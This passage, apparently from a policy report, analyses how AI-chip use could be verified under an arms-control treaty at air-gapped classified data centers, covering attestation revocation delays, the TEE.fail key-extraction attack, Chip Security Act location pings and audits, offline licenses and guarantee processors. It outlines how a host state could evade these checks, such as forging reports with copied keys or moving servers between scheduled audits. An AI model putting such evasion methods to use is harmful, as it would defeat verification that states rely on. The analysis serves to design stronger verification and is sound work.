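Suppose a thief copies a chip's private key 30 days before a contact, and Nvidia discovers the theft and revokes the certificate one day after the contact. A verifier with a connection would accept the thief's forged reports for 31 days. The verifier in the example region would accept them for 120 days, because the new status arrives only with the next delivery.

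If the inspecting party receives the original reports, it can avoid the extra 89 days by looking up the current status itself on day 90, when it would see that the chip's certificate is no longer valid. But it cannot tell from the nonce whether the chip signed its report before or after Nvidia revoked the certificate, so the cautious course is to discard the report and treat that chip as unchecked for the whole interval.

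It would be far worse if Nvidia revoked a certificate higher in the chain, shared by all the region's chips, because every reply would fail at once and 90 days of evidence would be lost. Nvidia recommends replacing a revoked device, and replacing all the region's chips would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues assume for an H100.

Revocation also depends on someone reporting the theft. If a thief breaks into a region, the owner may find traces and report them to Nvidia. But a host state that copies the keys from its own chips will tell nobody, so the certificates will remain valid. Current revocation data therefore gives the inspecting party less protection against the owner than it gives the owner against thieves.

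Reference values can also become outdated. If Nvidia found a serious flaw in its firmware the day after a delivery, a sealed verifier would keep approving the flawed version for another 89 days.

### How well the hardware protects its keys

Every proof so far assumes that only the chip can use its private key. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that breaks this assumption for the main processors next to the GPUs. The name refers to trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected areas of a processor where confidential computing takes place.

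The attack needs physical access. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, recorded the data passing between them, and recovered secret keys from the recordings. According to SC Media, the processors encrypt their memory with a method that always turns the same data into the same encrypted text, which gave the researchers patterns to work with. The device costs about $1,000, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. Two earlier attacks of this type, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older generation of memory.

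Some of the attestation keys came from "fully updated machines in trusted status", according to the researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), so installing every update would not have helped. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review of such attacks, describes how the team used a stolen key to sign a report with nonsensical measurements. Intel's check accepted the report at its highest level of trust.

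The stolen keys belonged to Intel and AMD processors, not Nvidia chips. They matter for Nvidia's system because it relies on the main processor's protected area to establish trust in the GPU and manage the GPU's data. The researchers showed that an attacker with such a key could run AI work on an Nvidia GPU without any of the protections. *TEE.fail*, a conference poster on the attack (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), notes that these protections have moved from PC-type hardware to server processors, which now shield whole virtual machines.

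This hardware could support two kinds of claim under a treaty, and the attack affects them differently. A report signed with the GPU's own key can still show which chip it is and what firmware it runs, since none of these accounts describes anyone reading that key. A claim about which program a server was running also needs the main processor's key, and a host state could forge such a claim for the price of a laptop.

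Intel and AMD do not plan to fix the problem. In its reply to *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept to its earlier position that its product is not meant to resist physical attacks of this type, and AMD took the same view. According to the review, an update to the processor's internal code cannot repair the memory encryption. Nvidia's license terms include an acknowledgment that "no technology is absolutely secure".

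That position makes sense for an ordinary cloud, where guards keep strangers away from the servers. In a classified region, the guards work for the host state, which treaty verifiers have to assume is the attacker.

Nvidia has published only part of the design of its chips' protections, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructed much of it through experiments on H100s. With the protections on, the server could still read 1,042 of about 4.2 million positions in the chip's control area. The researchers could not tell what all of these positions did, and asked Nvidia to explain. They also found that some message details crossed unprotected memory in readable form and that the timing of data transfers could reveal something about their size. These leaks affect the secrecy of a customer's work but do not let anyone forge a report. Still, an inspecting party would be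 relying on the same partly documented design, and would probably want to examine it before signing a treaty.

Software and firmware flaws are more common than physical attacks and easier to repair. Unmitigated Risk lists a 2023 attack that defeated AMD's protections through software alone, attacks on Intel's equivalent in 2024, and a weakness Google found in February 2025 in how AMD processors check updates to their internal code. Vendors can usually fix such flaws with an update, but a sealed region would receive it late.

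Physical theft of a key is harder to undo. An inspector might notice a device attached to a server's memory, but the host state could remove it before the visit. The copied key would keep working until someone discovered the theft and revoked the certificate.

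## The Chip Security Act: location checks and the alternatives to them

A signed report shows which chip produced it, but not where the chip is. US lawmakers want to know the location because smugglers take advanced AI chips to China despite US export controls. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged the smuggling at a Senate hearing on December 3. The Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill, would require a way to verify that exported chips have not gone to forbidden countries. Although the bill deals with smuggling rather than treaties, its drafters faced the same problem of deciding what evidence to accept from a site whose chips cannot respond over a network.

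### How a ping limits distance

A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another to see how long the reply takes. In a location check, a landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer. The chip signs the nonce with its own key, as it does for attestation, and sends it back. Without the signature, any computer near the server could answer in the chip's place.

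No signal travels faster than light, so the delay puts a limit on the distance:

**maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. Light in optical fiber moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which would lower the limit to about 100 kilometers. The larger figure is safer because a cheater could use a radio link that is faster than fiber.

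The host can make the chip look farther away by delaying a reply, but not closer than it is, because the reply cannot travel faster than light. Busy networks also cause delays, so the server sends several pings and keeps the fastest result. Pings from several servers narrow the area where the chip could be.

Export controls can work with rough location estimates. Singapore is about 2,000 kilometers from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a chip whose reply reaches a server in Singapore within 13 milliseconds cannot be in any Chinese province. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too imprecise for a treaty, because a chip could move from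 a declared data center to a hidden one ten miles away and still pass.

A ping also depends on the chip's key staying secret. A state that had copied the key could put it on a computer near the landmark server and run the chip somewhere else.

### Why a sealed site cannot answer

An air gap blocks both the challenge and the reply. An inbound one-way transfer device could deliver the challenge, but the reply would have to wait for the next contact. If the reply arrived after 90 days, the formula would give a maximum distance of about 1.2 trillion kilometers, or an eighth of a light-year.

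No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometers apart along the surface, so a reply that takes longer than 133 milliseconds could have come from anywhere on Earth. A two-way data guard would have to examine and release each reply well within that time, which no human reviewer could do. A guard that took a tenth of a second would add 15,000 kilometers to the upper limit on the chip's distance.

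An inspector could instead carry a landmark server into the region. Replies within a tenth of a millisecond would show that the chips were within 15 kilometers of the server, whose position the inspector could see. If the server challenged all 100,000 chips in the example region within a few minutes and they all replied that fast, they would all have to be nearby at the same time, unless someone had copied their keys. This would quickly check a declared inventory, but it requires a visit.

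### Four ways to comply

Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan filed a version of the bill on June 28, 2026, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that companies export, or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to another country that the department names.

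The amendment lists four kinds of mechanism.

| Option | What it involves | Does it work behind an air gap? |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audits | Periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site | Yes, if the auditors can get in |
| Custody statements | A company or other reliable entity periodically confirms that all the chips are accounted for | Yes, because only the statement has to leave |
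| Pings | A trusted landmark server checks the chip's location through secure software or firmware | No |
| Other proof | Any method that the department decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip | Depends on the method |

The amendment calls the second option "attestations", but people sign these statements, not chips. "Custody statement" avoids confusion with the chip reports described earlier.

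Supporters of the bill have said the audits would protect offline deployments, since a customer that cannot connect its chips could admit auditors instead. But the bill lets the Commerce Department decide which method to require. The department can set different requirements for different regions and parties, and the bill does not guarantee an air-gapped site the option that suits it.

For the custody statement to qualify, the department must determine that a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary verifiably certifies continuous and sufficiently secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. In the example region, the statement would have to account for the roughly 500 chips that fail between contacts, and an outsider would still have to trust the company that signed it.

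Under Huizenga, the final rule may also require a report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, whenever a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries. The rule must first allow reasonable time for repairs. If the department required pings everywhere, sealed sites abroad would always fail, and BIS would have trouble telling them apart from a smuggler's warehouse.

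### A top-secret region at home and one on allied soil

Two exclusions in the amendment matter a great deal for classified clouds. It does not direct the Commerce Department either to apply any of its requirements to chips in the United States or to require anything that could hinder a chip's performance, such as a kill switch or geofencing (a lock that stops the chip from working outside a set area).

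The Chip Security Act would add no requirements for a top-secret region inside the United States. Amazon could install 100,000 exportable chips there without a location ping, an audit or a custody statement. The law would therefore give the US government no evidence about such a region to offer a treaty partner.

If the same region were in an allied country, its chips would be exports, and Huizenga contains no general exception for classified or military customers. If an American cloud company ran the region with its own staff, a custody statement would be the natural choice, because the company would already control the chips, repair them and destroy the failed ones. The statement could leave the region as an ordinary reviewed document.

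An ally that ran the region itself, for example on racks it had bought from Google, would have more difficulty. Its defense ministry might count as an entity the Commerce Department considers reliable. But the condition about continuous control refers only to American companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear what a foreign ministry would have to prove. The ally might have to admit auditors or propose something under the fourth option.

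The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. An allied ministry would then have part of its classified inventory on file in Washington and might want the record to be classified.

A waiver would probably not help. The Commerce Secretary could waive the requirements only after finding that they unduly burden US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export-control powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips the law does not cover. Secrecy at one site would justify at most the second finding. The Secretary would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis.

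Excluding a kill switch makes the scheme easier for a military customer to accept. A failed check would lead to a report and perhaps an investigation, but the chips would keep running. Legally, the exclusion is narrower than a ban because it leaves the department's other export-control powers in place. A treaty that required chips to stop working without fresh permission would need a different mechanism, such as an offline license.

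The amendment also does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, so companies could add the checks to existing chips through software. But the law would not give inspectors the tamper-proof clock that would help them date a sealed chip's reports.

### What the checks can achieve, and at what cost

In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared these methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. They found pings and physical inspections the most feasible. Pings were more robust than video inspections, inspections by mail, inventory software and other ways of locating a chip. They also cost less than physical inspections and scale better.

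The researchers recommend a central ping system, with inspectors following up on suspicious results. They expect it to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and think it would mainly help by giving investigators leads and raising smugglers' costs. They also warn that location checks have significant shortcomings, which they think have received too little attention.

A sealed site can use only the more expensive part of that combination. The cost per chip might still be reasonable, because one visit to the example region would cover 100,000 chips, whereas smaller customers would have the same number spread over dozens of sites.

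Under CSET's plan, each responsible entity would first choose its own method, and BIS could later mandate the best ones or keep the choice open. A mandate for pings alone would exclude classified sites. The plan also puts a certified third party in charge of the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Such conflicts would be worse under a treaty if either state ran the servers.

The chip industry has questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry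 Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

Nvidia's conduct has since supported Foster's account. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company announced on November 30 that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server data and communication delays to check whether they are in authorized places, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date.

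Rough location checks over a network therefore look feasible. But Nvidia designed the tool to help catch smugglers, and a treaty also has to deal with a state that attacks its own chips. The tool would not help with a sealed region anyway, because its measurements have to travel over a network.

### Audits that the host can see coming

Physical audits avoid the network problem, but they work much better when the host does not know the date. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March because it requires only "periodic" audits. Periodic audits can follow a published schedule, which gives the site time to move incriminating equipment. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that nuclear inspectors rely on random or short-notice visits. The June amendment kept the word "periodic", so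 the Commerce Department could require surprise audits in its rules but would not have to.

The example region's 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 servers with eight chips each. Suppose the host moves 5,000 chips, or 625 servers, to a hidden site. An auditor who arrives without warning and asks to see 59 servers picked at random from the declared list has about a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing.

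If audits took place on a fixed date every 90 days, the host could bring the servers back for each one, let the auditor find them all in place, and then take them away again. If the round trip took two weeks, the hidden site would still have the chips for 76 days. That is enough for 9.1 million chip-hours of work, compared with 10.8 million if the chips never had to return.

Scheduled audits are more useful against smugglers, who would struggle to get chips back from a buyer in China for a day. Rehman's objection is therefore more serious for a treaty, under which the host state would own both the declared site and any hidden one.

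Surprise audits are also harder at a top-secret site, because guards have to admit and escort the auditors and may have to hide other work first. Even a few hours' delay would be too short to bring back 625 servers from another city, but it might be long enough if the hidden site were next door.

### Status in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, in a version that required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's June amendment instead tied the requirement to recommendations the Commerce Department would make after its own study, which gives the department more discretion.

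Huizenga's amendment was meant for H.R. 8800, the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), according to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources*. Congress has passed this defense bill every year for more than half a century. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment.

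Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first endorsed the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the defense bill, along with a bill on chip sales to China and another on chipmaking equipment.

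Congress had not released the final text by December 4, when Faisal wrote that it could come as soon as that week. Faisal's article describes the bill as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the bill still includes an alternative to pings. The exact options, the exclusion for chips in the United States and the word "periodic" could still change.

If the June deadlines stayed in place and the president signed the bill at the end of December, the Commerce Department would have to send Congress its study by late July 2027. Draft rules would be due by late September and final rules by the end of the year. Requirements for stronger mechanisms could take until the end of 2030 or later.

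### What a treaty could borrow

The most useful idea for a treaty is that different sites can provide different kinds of proof. An ordinary commercial data center could answer pings, while a sealed one could admit auditors or have a trusted organization account for its chips. A treaty could also copy the duty to report failed checks, with time allowed for repairs so that a broken server is less likely to cause a diplomatic crisis. Copying the requirement to track chips until their disposal would make it harder to pass off a hidden server as scrap.

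The bill's enforcement would be harder to copy because it depends on American control over supply. A customer that refuses an audit risks losing its next shipment, but a treaty partner that already owns its chips, or makes its own, has much less to lose.

The US government alone would also decide which companies are reliable and which countries are forbidden. China would not accept an American company's custody statement just because the Commerce Department trusted the company, and the United States would not accept a Chinese company's statement on the same basis. Two equal powers would have to agree on who may sign such statements, or each would need its own cleared body inside the other's system.

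An export-control officer can close a case after finding the chip in the approved building, but a treaty inspector would also need to know what the chip had been used for there. Pings, audits and custody statements provide almost no evidence of that.

Reciprocity may be the hardest part to negotiate. Beijing denounced the chip measures in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If American negotiators asked to audit sealed clouds in China, Chinese negotiators could ask for the same access to Amazon's top-secret regions. The June amendment would not require even the US government to check the chips there.

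## Offline licenses: usage permits carried in by hand

A licensed chip would stop by itself once its permission ran out, whereas under the Chip Security Act, a chip that failed a location check would keep running while officials investigated. The idea dates from January 2024, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, proposed "operating licenses" for AI chips in *Secure, Governable Chips*. The manufacturer or a regulator would periodically renew a key that the chip needs to operate, much like a product license for software. A RAND report from the same month called its own version offline licensing.

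*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Three include offline licenses and four include kill switches. Only Scher and Thiergart's survey includes both. Koopmanschap and Barten expect licenses to reduce inspectors' work on site.

An air gap causes less trouble for licenses than for pings or attestation, because licenses travel inward and need no quick reply. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a minimal licensing scheme that chipmakers could deliver as a firmware update. The scheme is meant to enforce US export controls, and the paper leaves open who would issue the licenses. Under a treaty, the issuer would be the inspecting party or a body set up by both sides.

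### From the license file to the halt

Petrie's license is a small file containing the identity of one chip, a license number, a number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) and the regulator's signature. Every AI chip can count its cycles, and the count closely tracks how long the chip has been in use. No one can tell from the count what the chip computed.

The chip handles the license as follows.

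1. At start-up, the chip confirms that its manufacturer signed the firmware. The regulator's public key is part of that firmware, so an owner who swapped in a different key would break the manufacturer's signature.
2. The chip looks in its memory for a license that matches its own identity, has a higher number than any it has used before, allows a plausible number of cycles and carries a valid signature. If it finds none, it returns an error message and does no computing.
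3. The chip permanently records the license number and adds the allowed cycles to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another license.

The memory should ideally hold several licenses, so that the chip can go from one to the next without interrupting its work.

Petrie describes how to license air-gapped chips. The owner collects the chips' identities and sends them to the regulator, in the simplest case by email. The regulator may also ask where the chips are and what they are used for. It then signs a license for each chip, and the chip manufacturer can pass the license files on to the owner.

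In the example region, the chips' identities would have to go through the release review once, and those of replacement chips would have to go through it later. The licenses would come in as ordinary files, on a disc or through a one-way transfer device. At a kilobyte each, 100,000 licenses would take 100 megabytes.

Licenses address completeness better than attestation does, because an undeclared chip would get no license and would not run. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest using licenses against a state that claims to have lost chips but secretly runs them elsewhere. If the host state moved some of the example region's supposedly failed chips to a hidden site, those chips would stop running when their last licenses expired.

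Offline licensing works only for chips with the licensing firmware, so older chips and those a state makes for itself could still run unlicensed. A license also stays valid wherever the chip goes, so the host state could move a chip that was still on the declared list and keep running it. Because the meter does not distinguish between types of work, the host state could complete a forbidden 5,000-chip training run using licenses the inspecting party had issued in good faith. Withholding renewal is useful mainly after the inspecting party has discovered a violation in some other way.

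### How long should a license last?

The owner can copy a license file. Requiring each new license to have a higher number than the last prevents reuse only if the owner can't tamper with the chip's record of past numbers. With ordinary flash memory, an owner could save a copy of the record, use a license, restore the old record and use the same license again.

Petrie suggests storing the record in fuses, tiny links that the chip can burn but never restore. Chips already use fuses to stop anyone from reinstalling older firmware. He estimates that tens or hundreds of bits might be free, but public documents do not show how many the H100 has left. The table assumes 100 spare bits, one bit per license and a chip that runs continuously at 1.7 gigahertz (1.7 billion cycles a second).

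| Cycles per license | Running time | Licenses per chip in 90 days | Time until the fuses run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ (Petrie's sample license) | 6.8 days | 14 | Under 2 years |
| 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 30 days | 3 | About 8 years |
| 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 90 days | 1 | About 25 years |

With the longest license, a courier could bring one file per chip at each contact. But nobody can recall a license that a chip already holds. If the inspecting party found a violation the day after a delivery, the chips could run for another 89 days, long enough for 5,000 of them to complete 99% of the 90-day training run described earlier.

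With the sample license, 5,000 chips could do only about 8% of that run after approval stopped. The region would need a delivery every week, which would be tedious by courier but easy through an inbound one-way device. The number of fuses would then limit how often licenses could be renewed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) assumes that AI chips last about three years. To spread 100 fuse bits over that time, each license would have to last 11 days.

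Restarts make long licenses less attractive. In Petrie's design, a chip loses the rest of its current license when the power goes off. A chip that restarted once a month would use up three 90-day licenses in 90 days, and staff would want spares for unplanned restarts. If the chip ran without a restart, each spare would allow another 90 days of work after approval had stopped. Short licenses waste less, and a spare one-week license would give a violator only another week.

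A host state could also stockpile licenses on purpose. If it switched its chips off every other week, it would have about six months' worth of unused weekly licenses after a year. To prevent this, Petrie proposes issuing more licenses only after the chip has sent a signed report showing which ones it has used.

Such reports remain useful despite the air gap because license numbers only go up. A report that a chip has used license 14 is true even if it takes 90 days to arrive by courier. The inspecting party would see the reports at each contact, so the host state could hoard only licenses it had received since the previous contact.

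### Why a fresh request suits a sealed site badly

For chips without secure memory to record used licenses, Petrie describes a variant in which the chip creates a request containing random data each time it starts. The owner sends the request to the regulator, which signs and returns it. The signature is valid only for that request, so an old approval can't be reused. The chip needs a new approval when its allowance runs out.

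On a connected network, this could take seconds. In the example region, a power failure on day 10 would leave all 100,000 chips waiting until day 90 to send their requests, a loss of 192 million chip-hours. If the regulator could not sign the requests during that contact, the chips would wait until day 180. An inbound one-way device would not help, because the requests have to go out. Numbered licenses avoid the problem because staff can keep the next one ready inside the region.

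The random data would also give the host state's reviewers the same worry about covert channels as a signature does.

### Moving the lock into the circuits

Petrie admits that a firmware-only scheme is vulnerable to physical attacks, though these might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. He suggests comparing several meters and having the chip discard its remaining allowance if they disagree.

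The company that signs the firmware could get around a treaty more simply by signing a second version without the license check. Petrie considers a stolen signing key or a corrupt employee, but a host state with its own chipmakers could order one of them to sign that version.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the license check into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small "security blocks" would each control an essential chip function, such as routing data, and would disable it unless the block had recently received a valid license. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5% to the 80 billion in an H100. The regulator's public key would be hardwired, so firmware updates couldn't change it, and the main design stores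 no secret key that an attacker could steal.

Petrie mainly considers a secret, billion-dollar, non-government project that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more. A state attacking its own chips is the harder case, and a violation with 5,000 chips would fall below that threshold.

This design also requires fresh requests again, because every block starts with an allowance of zero at power-on and each license must correspond to a new nonce from that block. The nonces from one chip total about ten kilobytes, which Petrie acknowledges may raise fears of leaks from air-gapped data centers. One round of nonces from the example region would be a gigabyte of random-looking data. He mentions carrying nonces and licenses on storage devices as an emergency measure, but a sealed site would have to do it routinely.

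One of his alternative blocks might solve this. It forms each nonce from its own identity and a count of the licenses it has used, so an outsider could predict the next nonce. The inspecting party could presumably sign the next license without receiving a request, and staff could store it for the next restart. The block would need about 2,000 bits of write-once memory for five years of daily licenses. But writing to that memory takes a high voltage from outside the block, and an attacker who cut off that voltage might be able to keep the count from rising and reuse a license.

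### A processor that enforces agreed rules

Off-switches can stop a chip but cannot distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor that could. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and everything else, with access to all data and instructions going in and out. A sealed enclosure would hold both and erase their secret keys if anyone tried to open it. The guarantee processor could sign statements about the chip's work or block work that broke a rule, such as a training run above an agreed size.

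Signed updates could change the rules. A chip might have to install one every three months to keep working, which would fit the example region's 90-day contact interval. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also calls for a reliable real-time clock, which current attestation lacks. With such a clock, a license could expire on a fixed date, which would make hoarding pointless.

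The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) predicted that the design's local checks would remove the need for chip registries, location checks and even human inspections. But by April 2025, Aarne and Petrie thought a treaty would probably still need some chip tracking and some inspections to catch tampering.

They also describe how a sensitive facility, such as a biology laboratory that analyzes dangerous data on powerful chips, could use these processors. The laboratory wants to show outsiders that it is doing conventional analysis and not training a powerful AI model on the data, without revealing the analysis itself. The processors could confirm this if other measures kept the data from being moved to machines elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie suggest that military data centers could work similarly behind an air gap, releasing only "minimal, verifiable statements of compliance".

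In the example region, each guarantee processor would record the jobs on its chip and the time the chip spent idle. The records would have to account for all 216 million chip-hours between contacts. If the host state left out a 5,000-chip training run, the total would be 5% short. If the records were complete and no job exceeded the limit, the processors would sign one short statement to that effect. A reviewer could read it in a minute, whereas a daily log would run to nine million lines.

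The scheme covers only the region, so the host state could still move a job to a machine without a guarantee processor elsewhere on the top-secret networks. The processors also cannot monitor how people use results that have left the chip.

### What is built and what is only designed

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Signed firmware with protection against older versions | Present in Nvidia's H100, according to its product brief |
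| Licenses that unlock features of a processor | Intel has deployed them commercially as Intel On Demand, as O’Gara and colleagues note |
| Offline licenses for AI chips | A firmware design; Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept |
| Embedded off-switches | A circuit design |
| Guarantee processor and sealed enclosure | A design that could use existing open-source security components |
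| Licenses that several states must sign | A concept |

Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware version could be in use within a year. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review of the field, Ansari still classed off-switches and hardware-enforced licenses as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari ranked control by several states lower, as "speculative".

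Hardware versions would take longer. CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop strong enough protection, and Ansari cites an estimate that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of the guarantee processor is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

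### Would a state let a rival license its military?

If China had to sign the licenses for an American top-secret region, it could refuse to sign the next batch in a crisis, and all 100,000 chips would stop within 90 days. Few American officials would accept that, and Chinese officials would have the same objection to an American signature on their own military's licenses.

Ansari argues that the main obstacle to remote disablement is political, because the ability to disable chips remotely would create "a single point of geopolitical leverage". The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with the consent of their governments, but it cannot switch them off.

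Offline licenses work more slowly than a kill switch. Petrie and colleagues point out that an owner can block any "stop" signal, so the only reliable way to turn a chip off is to withhold its next license. A rival therefore could not shut down the region on the morning of an attack, but it could stop signing licenses three months earlier. A war might also outlast the licenses already delivered.

#### More than one signature

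Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction such as two-thirds of them. Whether this protects the host state depends on who holds the keys. If a license needs *k* of *n* signatures, a bloc with *k* keys can license its own chips whenever it likes, and a bloc with *n* − *k* + 1 keys can block every license.

Suppose a permit needs *k* of *n* signatures and two rival blocs hold all the keys. If the host state's bloc has at least *k* keys, it can approve its own permits. If it has fewer, the other bloc has at least *n* − *k* + 1 and can shut the region down by refusing to sign. Adding a neutral signer can prevent both outcomes. With two keys for each bloc, one for a neutral state and three signatures required, neither bloc could issue or block a permit alone. But if the blocs disagreed, the neutral state would decide whether a great power's military computers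 ran. No one has settled what should happen when a signer fails to respond.

Aarne and Petrie also consider having chips accept a license from any one of several major states. That would keep a rival from disabling a major state's chips, but it would also let the major state license its own chips after a violation.

Another of their options gives each bloc a veto over much of the other's computing. Fear of retaliation might then keep both sides signing each other's licenses. But one side could secretly defeat the lock on its own chips and then withhold signatures from the other.

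Partly for this reason, they think an agreement that only verifies compliance would probably be more stable than one that chips enforce. If a state breaks a verification agreement, its rival can respond immediately, whereas enforced rules would keep the rival's chips locked while it looked for a way around them. In their simple model, cheating first pays only if

**value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × chance of winning > 1**

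If winning an AI race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and an uncontrolled race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, cheating is worthwhile only with a better than 74% chance of winning. An air gap could raise a cheater's chance of winning by delaying detection for up to 90 days, even without locked chips.

#### Slowing chips down instead of stopping them

A chip whose license had expired could keep working at a lower speed. Ansari reports that the RAND scheme would cut its performance to 1% of normal. At that speed, the example region would do as much work as 1,000 chips at full speed and would need 450 days to match the 5,000-chip training run. At 5% it would need 90 days, so the limit would have to be well below 5%.

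One percent may be too little for a military, since an AI model that normally answers in a second might take more than a minute and a half. Petrie and colleagues suggest a more useful fallback, a set of basic rules that always allows certain work, such as running models that the signers have approved. A military could then keep using its current models during a dispute but could not train new ones. Petrie and colleagues warn that flaws in such rules would be hard to fix later. The list of approved models would also go out of date quickly, since the Pentagon replaced most of its classified models in about seven months and each new model would need the signers' approval.

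#### A reserve for emergencies

The host state could keep extra licenses in a sealed store, and inspectors could check the seal at each visit. But a violator could also use every day of operation that the reserve adds for a war. If the reserve covered all 100,000 chips, the region could do the work of the 5,000-chip run in four and a half days. A year-long reserve that allowed less work than that run could cover only about 1,200 chips. With either throttling or reserves, the host state can therefore count on roughly 1% of its region whatever its rival does, which might be enough for a few essential systems.

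#### Commitments without a foreign signature

The host state could have its own chips grant the licenses under watch, or it could do without licenses. Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", in which an owner locks its chips into a rule that it cannot undo for a fixed time. The chips can prove to others that the lock is in place. A defense ministry could rule out large training runs on its chips for six months without giving any foreign government the power to switch anything off.

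This approach would also avoid much of the freshness problem. Unlike an attestation report, a signed commitment covers a period that has not yet ended, so a courier's delay matters less. The approach would depend entirely on the enclosure and the clock resisting tampering by the host state's engineers.

The host state would be free to leave when its commitment expired. If it made 180-day commitments and renewed them at every 90-day contact, a missed renewal would give the inspecting party 90 days' notice before the rule stopped applying to the chips.

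## Activity records kept inside and sampled later

A treaty could also let the chips run freely and have part of their work checked afterwards. The host state would keep full records of the work inside the region and hand over only hash commitments to them. Months later, the inspecting party could pick some of the records and have them checked against the commitments.

A common type of hash function turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Changing one letter changes the whole result, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. Outsiders cannot work backwards from the hash to the file, but they can test guesses. If a record contained only a number from 1 to 100, anyone could hash all hundred possibilities and see which one matched. The host state would therefore have to add random data to short records before hashing them.

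### Snapshots of a model in training

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed an early version of this approach for large training runs. At random moments, each chip would hash the model weights in its memory and store the hash. The owner would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read out the stored hashes and ask the owner for the transcript of the run that produced each one. They could re-run parts of the training to check that the transcript was genuine.

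As with the surprise audit of servers described earlier, checking 59 chips at random would very probably expose a forbidden run on 5,000 of the example region's chips. Each chip can store its hashes until an inspection, which Shavit notes is convenient for air-gapped data centers. The owner could also send the sampled chips to a neutral site, but a top-secret agency would probably refuse, since it may destroy even broken hardware rather than let it leave.

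The main weakness is that each chip records its own work. A host state that replaced the firmware could turn off the snapshots. The scheme also focuses on training, but a treaty might restrict how states use finished models too.

### Recording traffic outside the chips

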